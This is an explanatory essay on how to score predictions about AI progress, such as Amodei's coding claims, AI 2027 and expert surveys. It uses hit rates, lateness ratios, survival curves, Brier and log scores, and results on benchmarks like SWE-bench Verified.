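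Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each one to a single date, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The dates were often fifty years apart, but 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36%, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. That is soon enough to make the subject seem important, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

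The study also became known for a mistaken finding that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column that recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

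Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's actual field, in an analysis published in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*. Among researchers working on human-level AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Those trying to build human-level AI were therefore among the most optimistic, though each group was small.

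By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed, and none could have succeeded because human-level AI didn't exist. The formula would give 1/17, or 6%. But all 15 depended on the same event, so they count as far fewer than 15 independent tests. If human-level AI had arrived in 1990, many of them would have come true together.

The study is also a poor match for "very soon" claims because its forecasts look much further ahead. Someone who says "twenty years" is unlikely ever to face the deadline, whereas Amodei had to answer questions about his within seven months. The study's warning still applies, though, that a popular interval, whether twenty years or six months, may reflect what feels natural to say more than any calculation.

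### Measuring how late a milestone is

In a hit rate, a milestone that arrives a week late counts the same as one that never arrives. The lateness ratio, actual time divided by predicted time, separates the two. A ratio of 1 means the milestone arrived exactly on time.

The middle of Amodei's range for his 90% claim was 4.5 months. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic as a whole would reach 90% after 9 to 15 months, which gives a ratio of 2 to 3.3. The ratio falls to between 1.5 and 2.5 if it is measured against the end of Amodei's range, six months, so a scorer comparing several claims has to use the same point in each range.

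Calculating a ratio requires an arrival date, but dropping every claim without one can mislead, because those claims are often the latest of all. Among the expert forecasts in Mullins's study whose events had occurred, the events came an average of six years before the predicted date, which makes the experts look too cautious. But that average covers only 19 of 58 forecasts. Most of the others had no arrival date, and some of those events may never happen. Mullins's general conclusion, that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, has the same weakness because it rests on 236 of 423 forecasts.

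A survival curve avoids dropping the open claims, just as it lets medical researchers include patients who are still alive when a study ends. The curve shows the share of milestones that have not arrived by each lateness ratio. Each open claim counts until the latest date with information, then leaves the calculation. Whenever a milestone arrives, the scorer multiplies the current share by the fraction of the remaining claims that are still open afterward.

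The table below does this for seven claims, measured against the end of each predicted range. Six come from the recent claims. The seventh, from Taylor's collection, was made at the end of 2024 and predicted that a downloadable model would match OpenAI's o3 by the third quarter of 2025. According to Taylor, one did so in the fourth quarter.

| Lateness ratio | Claim | Status | Claims still followed | Share not yet arrived |
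|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Musk: AI surpasses people at any digital task | Open | 7 | 100% |
| 0.6 | Schrittwieser: full-day tasks, at 50% success | Arrived | 6 | 83% |
| 0.8 | Amodei: most or all of software engineers' work | Open | 5 | 83% |
| 0.89 | Mostaque: any job done at a screen | Open | 4 | 83% |
| 0.93 | OpenAI: research intern, by its own definition | Arrived | 3 | 56% |
| Up to 1.3 | A downloadable model as good as o3 | Arrived | 2 | 28% |
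| 2.3 | Amodei: 90% of Anthropic's merged code | Not shown by May 2026 | 1 | 28% |

When Schrittwieser's milestone was reached, for example, five of the six remaining claims were still unfulfilled, so the share fell to 5/6, or 83%. When OpenAI's was reached, two of the remaining three were still unfulfilled, so the share fell to 83% × 2/3, or 56%.

Dropping the four open claims would leave ratios of 0.6, 0.93 and 1.3, which would make the typical milestone appear to arrive slightly early. With the open claims included, the share of milestones not yet reached doesn't fall below half until a ratio of about 1.3.

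Seven claims are enough to show the method but not to estimate a typical delay. They were included because their dates are known, and two of the three milestones counted as reached depend on lenient readings. The calculation also assumes that an open claim has the same prospects as the others still unmet after the same length of time. Musk's and Mostaque's milestones are much harder than Schrittwieser's, so the true curve probably falls more slowly.

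### When progress speeds up

A base rate comes from past predictions, so it would make people too sceptical if AI is now improving much faster than before. Claims that would have failed in slower decades might now come true. This is a good reason not to apply Mullins's 37%, or the failed predictions of human-level AI, to a claim about next year.

This objection is much weaker against the rate for recent claims, all of which date from 2024 or later. The people who made them expected fast progress and often got it. AI's share of Anthropic's code rose rapidly, but Amodei's claim still missed its deadline because he had predicted an even faster rise. The success of these claims depends on whether progress is faster than forecasters expect, and their expectations tend to rise with it.

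Suppose someone predicts a milestone in six months that would take 18 months at the current pace. If progress immediately doubles in speed, the milestone takes nine months and the lateness ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, so the prediction is still wrong. Progress would have to triple in speed for the prediction to come true on time.

The State of AI Report's grades for its own predictions allow a rough test of whether faster progress has made predictions about AI come true more often. Its hit rate fell from 53% (16 of 30) for predictions made from 2018 to 2021 to 44% (17 of 39) for those made from 2022 to 2025. If partial hits get half credit, the rates are 58% and 56%. Among the predictions it labels as research, which are closest to claims about what AI can do, 6 of 10 were hits in the first period and 4 of 8 in the second.

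These numbers are small, and many of the predictions have little to do with the speed of AI research. The review's predictions may also have become more ambitious as the field advanced, which would hide an improvement. But company leaders' predictions would probably become more ambitious too, because they base each new one on the latest models. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress published in 2025, allows a more direct comparison of actual and expected pace, described in *How numerical forecasts of coding progress came out*.

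Faster progress makes an old missed prediction a worse guide to the present. A claim's failure in September 2025 is weak evidence of whether its milestone has arrived by November 2026, and someone who marked it false and never checked again could be badly out of date. The survival curve helps because it tracks a missed claim until its milestone arrives.

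## Scoring a single claim

A hit rate counts Dario Amodei's 90% claim as one miss, and would do so whether he had been certain or had thought the event barely more likely than not. The first mistake would be much worse, so a good score takes account of how confident the forecaster was.

### Why right or wrong isn't enough

In *Scoring Rules*, Zhang and Ding imagine a series of events that each have a 60% chance of happening. One forecaster knows this, while another, Jean, always thinks the chance is 100%. If they win a point for each correct yes-or-no bet and lose one for each wrong bet, both will always bet yes and get the same score, so Jean isn't penalized for overconfidence.

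Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, someone who said 90% would earn 0.9 points if the event happened and 0.1 if it didn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points for saying 60%, but 0.6 points for saying 100%.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule strictly proper if every other answer does worse on average. Right-or-wrong scoring is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 60% gets the same score by stating 100%.

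### Two scores that reward honesty

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters were "playing the system" instead of predicting the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) he proposed the score that now has his name. For a single event it is usually written:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. (Brier's original formula adds the squares for both outcomes, which doubles every score.)

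To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. The score will be (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the forecaster should expect an average of:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's stated probability doesn't affect the second term. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so any exaggeration makes the expected score worse by the square of its size. Someone who believes a claim has a 60% chance of being true can expect a score of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%.

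The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = log₂(probability given to the outcome)

Higher scores are better here, and the best possible score is zero. If the logarithms are base 2, scores are measured in bits, and a forecaster who gave the actual outcome twice the probability that a rival did scores one bit higher.

Under this rule too, forecasters expect the best score when they report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. Raising p slightly improves the score if the event happens and worsens it if it doesn't. Weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each outcome is, the gain is proportional to q/p and the loss to (1 − q)/(1 − p). The gain is larger when p is below q and the loss is larger when p is above q, so the expected score is highest when p equals q.

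The two scores differ most for extreme forecasts. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance has a Brier score of 0.98, and someone who gave it 0.01% has a barely different score of 0.9998. Their log scores are −6.6 and −13.3 bits. Someone who called the event impossible has a log score of minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts afterwards can offset. The Brier score is therefore safer for scoring public figures, who often state predictions as certain. The log score is better for comparing two forecasters on one event, because the difference between their scores measures how strongly the outcome favours one over the other.

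Readers of published scores also need to check whether higher or lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, while most recent work treats lower scores as better.

### Putting a number on "I think" and "may"

Both scores need a probability, and Amodei didn't give one. Surveys of how people understand such phrases can supply a rough figure.

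The closest match to "I think we'll be there" is "we believe". *Perception of Probability Words*, a 2019 online survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates, found a median answer of 75% for that phrase, with the middle half of answers between 65% and 85%. Amodei's wording may be a little weaker, judging by the finding in the title of *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024).

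The best evidence on how people interpret "may" is a quiz that more than 5,000 people took, which Kucharski made public in *CAPphrase*. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated the results for each phrase. The median answer for "may happen" was 40%, and the middle 80% of answers ran from 20% to 60%. The median for "will happen" was 100%. The photo caption that changed Amodei's "may" to "will" therefore more than doubled the probability a typical reader would take from it.

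These numbers measure what listeners understand, which could differ from what the speaker meant. Listeners also disagree with one another. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 articles and found that the average answer varied significantly between studies for 29 of 35 expressions. It cites an experiment in which answers for "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%.

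Official definitions don't solve the problem, because they differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares scales in which "likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% to the UN's climate panel and 60–90% to NATO. Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that British intelligence analysts use "realistic possibility" for a 40–50% chance. The quiz takers' median was 60%. In an older study, 23 NATO officers didn't follow a CIA official's scale for such phrases, even though they knew it.

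The best a scorer can do is take a low, a middle and a high figure from a survey and report the score for each. Using a survey makes it harder to pick whichever number gives the desired result. The second half of Amodei's claim, that "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all the code by March 2026, was false for the industry. Amodei would score 0.2 bits worse than a sceptic who gave it 5% if "may" meant 20%, 0.7 bits worse if it meant 40% and 1.2 bits worse if it meant 60%.

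A flat "will" is harder to score. If it means 100% and the event doesn't happen, the log score is minus infinity, but few speakers would bet everything they own on such a claim. One in ten of the quiz takers put "will happen" at about 91% or lower. At 91%, a failed prediction gets a log score of −3.5 bits.

### Amodei's claim in bits

Ryan Greenblatt's charitable reading gave the first half of Amodei's claim a 65% chance of coming true within six months. On the reading used for the main verdict, 90% of Anthropic's merged code, it didn't. Suppose a sceptic had given it 15%. The Brier scores are:

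Amodei: (0.65 − 0)² = 0.42

Sceptic: (0.15 − 0)² = 0.02

For the log score, Amodei had given a 35% chance to what actually happened and the sceptic 85%. The sceptic is therefore ahead by log₂(0.85/0.35), or about 1.3 bits. If 65% is too low a figure for "I think", the gap is wider:

| Probability given to Amodei | Where it comes from | His Brier score | Sceptic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Greenblatt's reading, and the bottom of the middle half for "we believe" | 0.42 | 1.3 bits |
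| 75% | The median for "we believe" | 0.56 | 1.8 bits |
| 85% | The top of the middle half for "we believe" | 0.72 | 2.5 bits |

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei if he had written down a full forecast. A sceptic who gave the claim a 30% chance would have won exactly 1 bit, and one who gave it 25% would have won 1.1, so he seems to have had a probability around there in mind. But he worked this out afterwards, so his estimate deserves less trust than a score based on a forecast written down beforehand.

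A sceptic who was certain that Amodei was wrong could have outscored him by at most 1.5 bits, because Amodei had given failure a 35% chance.

A lead of 1.3 bits multiplies the odds on the sceptic by 2.4. Someone who initially thought Amodei and the sceptic equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress should now favour the sceptic by 71% to 29%. Someone who was 80% sure that Amodei had the better picture, perhaps because Amodei could see inside Anthropic, should still be 62% sure. These are modest changes for a claim that people argued about for a year. Ten independent misses like this one would give the sceptic a lead of 13 bits, or odds of about 7,000 to one, but claims about coding agents are far from independent.

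### Scoring a forecast of when

A forecaster who says "65% by September" hasn't said how the other 35% is split between later dates and never. In a full forecast, the forecaster divides the future into periods and gives each a probability, including one for "later than all of these, or never". The log score then works as before, using the probability the forecaster gave to the period in which the milestone arrived.

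If the milestone hasn't arrived yet, the scorer uses the total probability the forecaster gave to dates after today. This treats "after today" as one of the possible outcomes, the one that has happened so far. A forecast can therefore be scored at any time, even if the milestone never arrives.

Suppose two people forecast when a coding agent will first pass some demanding test. Their probabilities are invented:

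| When the agent passes | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 6 | 50% | 5% |
| Months 7 to 12 | 30% | 10% |
| Months 13 to 24 | 15% | 25% |
| Later or never | 5% | 60% |

After six months, no agent has passed. The early forecaster had given this outcome a 50% probability and the late forecaster 95%, so the late forecaster leads by log₂(0.95/0.50), or about 0.9 bits. A newspaper might now report that the early forecaster was wrong.

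An agent passes the test in month eight. The early forecaster had given months 7 to 12 a 30% chance and the late forecaster had given them 10%, so the early forecaster now leads by log₂(0.30/0.10), or 1.6 bits. This score replaces the earlier one rather than adding to it. The early forecaster expected a pass too soon, but the late forecaster was off by more.

If no agent had passed, the late forecaster's lead would have grown to 2.1 bits after 12 months and 3.6 bits after 24 months. Since the leader can depend on when the scores are checked, a scorer should fix the dates in advance.

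Extending Amodei's claim in this way requires guesswork. Greenblatt's two numbers, 50% by four and a half months and 65% by six, fit a bell curve on a logarithmic time scale. That curve leaves about a 6% chance of waiting more than 14 months, until after May 2026, when Anthropic's published figure was "more than 80%". If the true share was still below 90% then, a sceptic who had given such a long wait a 50% chance would be about three bits ahead. But Amodei never said how likely a long delay was. If he would have given it 20%, the sceptic's lead would be only 1.3 bits.

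The log score gives no credit for near misses. A forecaster who put all the probability on June gets the same score whether the milestone comes in July or ten years later. Gneiting and Raftery describe an alternative, the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline. A forecaster whose date is off by a month is wrong only about the deadlines within that month. For a forecast of a single date, the score is the length of time between that date and the actual one. If the milestone hasn't arrived, a scorer can add up the Brier scores for the deadlines that have already passed.

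### How scoring goes wrong

How a claim is read can affect its score more than the probability assigned to it. If Amodei's claim had come true, he would have led the sceptic by log₂(0.65/0.15), or 2.1 bits. Changing the verdict from false to true therefore moves the score by 3.4 bits, compared with 1.2 bits between the top and bottom rows of the table for "I think". A claimant who also judges the claim controls the part of the calculation that affects the score most. When Amodei called his prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, he in effect awarded himself the 2.1 bits.

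Scoring rules written before the deadline help, even if someone other than the forecaster writes them. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", its term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt took "we expect" to mean about 50% and put his own probability at about 6%. He will count the prediction as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of three things: carry out AI research with virtually no human help, do the same for remote scientific work at a typical company or laboratory, or do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He invited corrections from anyone who thought he had misread the claim. On a logarithmic score, he will finish 0.9 bits ahead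 of Anthropic if the prediction fails and 3.1 bits behind if it comes true.

Even careful scoring rules can fail when the source they rely on changes. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (AI Digest, 2025) covers forecasts that 421 people made about the end of 2025. Four questions asked whether OpenAI would report a higher level of risk for its models in a given category. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its risk scale. Two of the four events had already happened, so those questions counted as "yes", and AI Digest said it would mark the other two "ambiguous".

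That was a reasonable decision, but it favours people who expected fast progress, because the two events that happened early count in their favour and nobody is marked down for the two that might have failed by December. A fairer rule, written in advance, would name a second source or a judge who can estimate what the old scale would have shown.

Vague speakers benefit when a scorer leaves out claims that can't be scored. Somebody who says "may" ten times and makes one safe prediction then has a perfect record. Treating each "may" as a 40% forecast removes the advantage, because each one then receives a Brier penalty of 0.16 if the event doesn't happen and 0.36 if it does. If the wording is too loose even for that, the scorer can publish the number of claims left out.

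Easy questions also improve a forecaster's score, so Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing forecasters directly only when they have answered exactly the same questions. Otherwise the scorer needs to allow for difficulty. Brier compared forecasters with someone who always gives the usual frequency. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, where lower is better, and a forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecasters clearly knew something about when it would rain.

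The opposite mistake is to criticize failed predictions so harshly that people stop making them. If a perfectly calibrated executive makes ten predictions at 65%, three or four should fail, and a journalist can make an embarrassing list of them. An executive who says only that AI will be transformative never appears on such a list. Greenblatt worried that his own post would add to this problem, so he planned to make an extra effort to praise company leaders who make meaningful short-term predictions. He suggested that they predict which software tasks AI will do on its own. A scorer can help by publishing the hits next to the misses and by giving the score as well as the verdict, because "wrong, at 65%" is a much milder criticism than "wrong".

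### When timing matters more

Scoring a prediction as a hit or a miss is right for someone whose decision takes effect on the deadline. Suppose the owner of a small software company had dismissed its code reviewers on 10 September 2025 because of a prediction that AI could replace them by then. If the AI became good enough only the following spring, bad changes would already have reached customers.

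Timing matters more for multi-year plans, such as what to teach programming students or whether to build tools for coding agents. If AI's share of Anthropic's merged code reached 90% in May 2026, 14 months after Amodei spoke, his best guess of four and a half months would have been nine and a half months too early. Someone who had said three years would have been right to doubt the September deadline, but their date would have been 22 months too late. A student starting a three-year degree in 2025 would then have been better prepared by listening to Amodei.

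## How numerical forecasts of coding progress came out

Scoring Dario Amodei's 90% claim involves guessing how sure he was. Written forecasts with a number and a date avoid most of that guesswork, and several groups have made them about AI since 2016. Some of their errors have been large, usually because AI improved faster than they expected. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, though, they overestimated progress.

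### Early forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. None of the four tested coding. They included MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Forecasters on a site called Hypermind expected AI to solve 12.7% of the MATH problems by June 2022. It solved 50.3%, and its MMLU score was ten points above their forecast.

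A year later, Steinhardt (2023) compared several sets of forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in*. He ranked himself and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, at the top, followed by AI experts from a 2022 tournament, then the tournament's superforecasters (people with a strong record on general questions), and Hypermind last. The tournament had asked about 2024, not 2023, so he judged its forecasts partly against newer ones on Metaculus.

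The experts' good result surprised him, because a year earlier he had thought they were worse than the forecasters. He suspects the change is partly due to effort, since the earlier expert predictions were remarks in hallway conversations, while the later ones were formal numbers with a small payment for accuracy. This is one person's impression, and experts who volunteer for a tournament may also be better forecasters than those who don't. Still, it suggests that experts predict more accurately when asked for a number.

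Numerical forecasts can be far off when forecasters miss recent results. In the first round of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 5% chance of scoring above 55% on MATH in 2024. They had overlooked a model that had just raised the record from 7% to 50%, and by June 2023 the best score was 69.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on the 38 questions that came due by mid-2025, though the tournament also covered subjects other than AI, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

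*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes a 2016 survey in which four AI researchers estimated when AI would write Python code. Their median answers were a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten. By 2021, the first version of GitHub Copilot was suggesting whole functions. Two other researchers, who were asked for the chance within ten years, said 79% on average. Six people are too few to show whether the different wording led to the higher estimate.

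*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports on a much larger survey, which AI Impacts ran in 2023. The 2,778 researchers surveyed gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch. They said the same about downloading a large language model and fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose). The journal version, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, describes these milestones in terms of what is feasible for AI, so the forecasts don't depend on whether anyone uses AI for such work.

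AI had probably reached the fine-tuning milestone by the end of 2025. By then, the best AI system had a higher average score than human experts on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research that includes a similar task. The forecast gave an even chance of arrival by 2028, which allows a substantial chance of arrival as early as 2025, so the early date doesn't make it a bad forecast.

Researchers' longer-range forecasts have been less stable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, so some change was reasonable. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that how a survey frames such a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

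### The AI 2025 survey

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, later compared the respondents' median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column below divides the actual gain by the forecast gain, so a figure above 1 means respondents underestimated the gain.

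| Measure | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
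| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

These are good forecasts for an unusually optimistic group, though two look better than they should. The RE-Bench outcome comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher. The FrontierMath forecast benefited from OpenAI's announcement, part-way through the survey, that its o3 model had scored 24%. That was already above the median forecast of the people who had answered before the announcement.

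Epoch AI read the reasons that some respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts and found two likely mistakes. Some had judged the benchmark to be hard without extrapolating from earlier scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at finding security holes attracts scrutiny. The survey's starting score of 35% was also out of date. AI Digest later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Starting from 45%, the 27 points of progress that respondents expected would give 72%, which is still ten points too low.

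The outdated starting figure explains even less of the error in the revenue forecasts. The three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, not $4.7 billion. It then grew almost fivefold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple. Even with the right starting figure, those respondents would have forecast at most about $19 billion.

Asked whether OpenAI would report higher levels of risk, the median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, although AI Digest had expected to mark the third ambiguous. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. If the third question had been marked ambiguous and excluded, the average would have been much better, at 0.14. Three related questions can't show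 much about calibration.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. The organisers have since opened a survey for 2026, and its forecasts can be scored after the year ends.

### Why the SWE-bench forecast was too high

Some respondents reasoned that companies were training their models to do well on SWE-bench Verified, and that scores usually rise quickly once a benchmark is half solved. Several started from o3's announced score of about 72%. But AI Digest says this score allowed five attempts at each problem, and the question allowed only one. The best single-attempt score in December 2024 was 62%, so these respondents started about ten points too high.

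Faulty tests in the benchmark may also have held scores down. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model that scored 80.9% would have passed nearly every problem it could.

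Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had capped scores at around 80%, since other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. It also found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the many models it had run. That leaves only 65 unsolved problems, so models must have passed at least 17 of the 82 with faulty tests, which is possible because a test that rejects some correct solutions can still accept others.

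The benchmark's faults probably didn't cap scores, but they made high scores much harder to reach than forecasters knew. The median forecast of 88% was higher than even the share of problems solved at least once by any model Epoch AI had tested. In September 2026, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

Contamination has the opposite effect. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could have remembered a fix instead of working it out. That may be how they passed some of the faulty tests. If they did remember fixes, the 80.9% overstates what the models could do on unfamiliar code, and the forecasters overestimated real ability by more than seven points. Nobody has measured the two effects well enough to say which is larger. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog sensibly decided to give less weight to high SWE-bench scores, and also to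 the slow rise in those scores as evidence of slow progress.

The latest estimate on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* was 81.8%, less than a point from the outcome. But forecasters there could keep updating as new scores came out. Forecasting near the deadline is much easier than forecasting a year ahead, so this isn't evidence that Metaculus forecasters were better than the survey respondents.

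### How AI 2027 graded itself

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over all coding early in 2027 and far surpassing people by the end of that year. Its *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Unlike most predictions of this kind, the scenario included enough numbers for its creators to grade it as events unfolded.

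The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 1 means that progress is as fast as in the scenario. If the scenario had a score rising from 40% to 60% in ten months, but the rise took 20 months, the pace would be 0.5.

Overall progress in 2025 was about 0.65 times as fast as in the scenario. If that pace continued, events would take 1/0.65, or about 1.54, times as long. The scenario put full coding automation at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, so it would instead arrive after about 32 months, at the end of 2027. Using this method, the AI Futures Project thought mid-2028 more likely, because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

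The 0.65 figure depends on how the grader combines the results. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power. To keep these from dominating the result, the AI Futures Project averaged the predictions within each subject and then combined the subjects, which gave a pace between 0.58 and 0.66. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Combining by subject is reasonable, since readers care more about what AI can do than about how many chips it uses, but the choice might change the result as much as a year of progress would.

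SWE-bench Verified was one of the clearest misses. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. The time horizon is harder to grade because the AI Futures Project had two predictions. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the project's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph the project had shared with readers, a curve that contained an error. The first figure is the right one for grading the model, and the second is the right one for grading what readers were told to expect.

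Later in 2026, the same forecasters raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 0.7 and 0.9 and used 0.75 as a working figure, which gives a lateness ratio of about 1.3. They had also removed older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer lowered the average. The estimate rose partly because AI did better in 2026 and partly because the list of predictions had changed.

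### Forecasts that were too cautious

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, came third out of the 421 people in the AI 2025 survey. On 14 January 2026, she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of roughly five hours.

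In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours. More than half of the doublings Cotra had expected by December had apparently happened within weeks. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Her January figures imply about a 1% chance of that outcome, if they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

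She traced the mistake to her choice of trend. A five-hour horizon that doubles every d days will grow in a year to:

5 × 2^(365/d) hours

The horizon had doubled about every 212 days since 2019, and extending that trend gives a horizon of 16 hours. The doubling time since 2024, 118 days, gives 43 hours, and the doubling time during 2025 alone, about three and a half months, gives 54. Cotra had started from a rule of thumb based on the longest trend and raised the result a little. She concluded that the latest year would have been a better guide than the previous seven.

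That lesson fits her forecast better than it fits the SWE-bench forecasts, where people who expected a recent jump to continue guessed too high. It is too early to say how wrong she was. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers her entire January range. Only 19 tasks in the suite take people longer than eight hours, and METR had timed people on five of them. Cotra doubts that her colleagues can make enough long tasks to measure the horizon at the end of the year, and if they can't, nobody will be able to settle either of her forecasts.

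In August she reviewed ten other forecasts from January. For each of five areas, she had chosen one task with about an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and a harder one with about a 20% chance. On Planned Obsolescence (2026), she judged that AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple story game that takes at least two hours to play. It had not clearly done any of the harder tasks, though it had proved new mathematical results that might deserve a paper in a top journal.

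Cotra's impression was that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The count alone doesn't show this. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. After seven and a half months, it had completed three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones. Her impression depends on how early in the year AI completed them and how easily. She relied heavily on two AI models to judge the results, and she notes that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

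The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. In late 2025, it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

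AI passed the experts' 2030 forecast of 14% around the start of 2026, but the set had only 15 problems, so 14% meant solving about two. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five and that earlier models had solved three between them. A model that solves five of 15 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The experts were still wrong about the question they answered, since the best score can't fall below 33%, but they may have been much less wrong about how well AI can program.

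The institute's spring 2026 survey asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This already exceeded the public's forecast, with more than seven months of the year left (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

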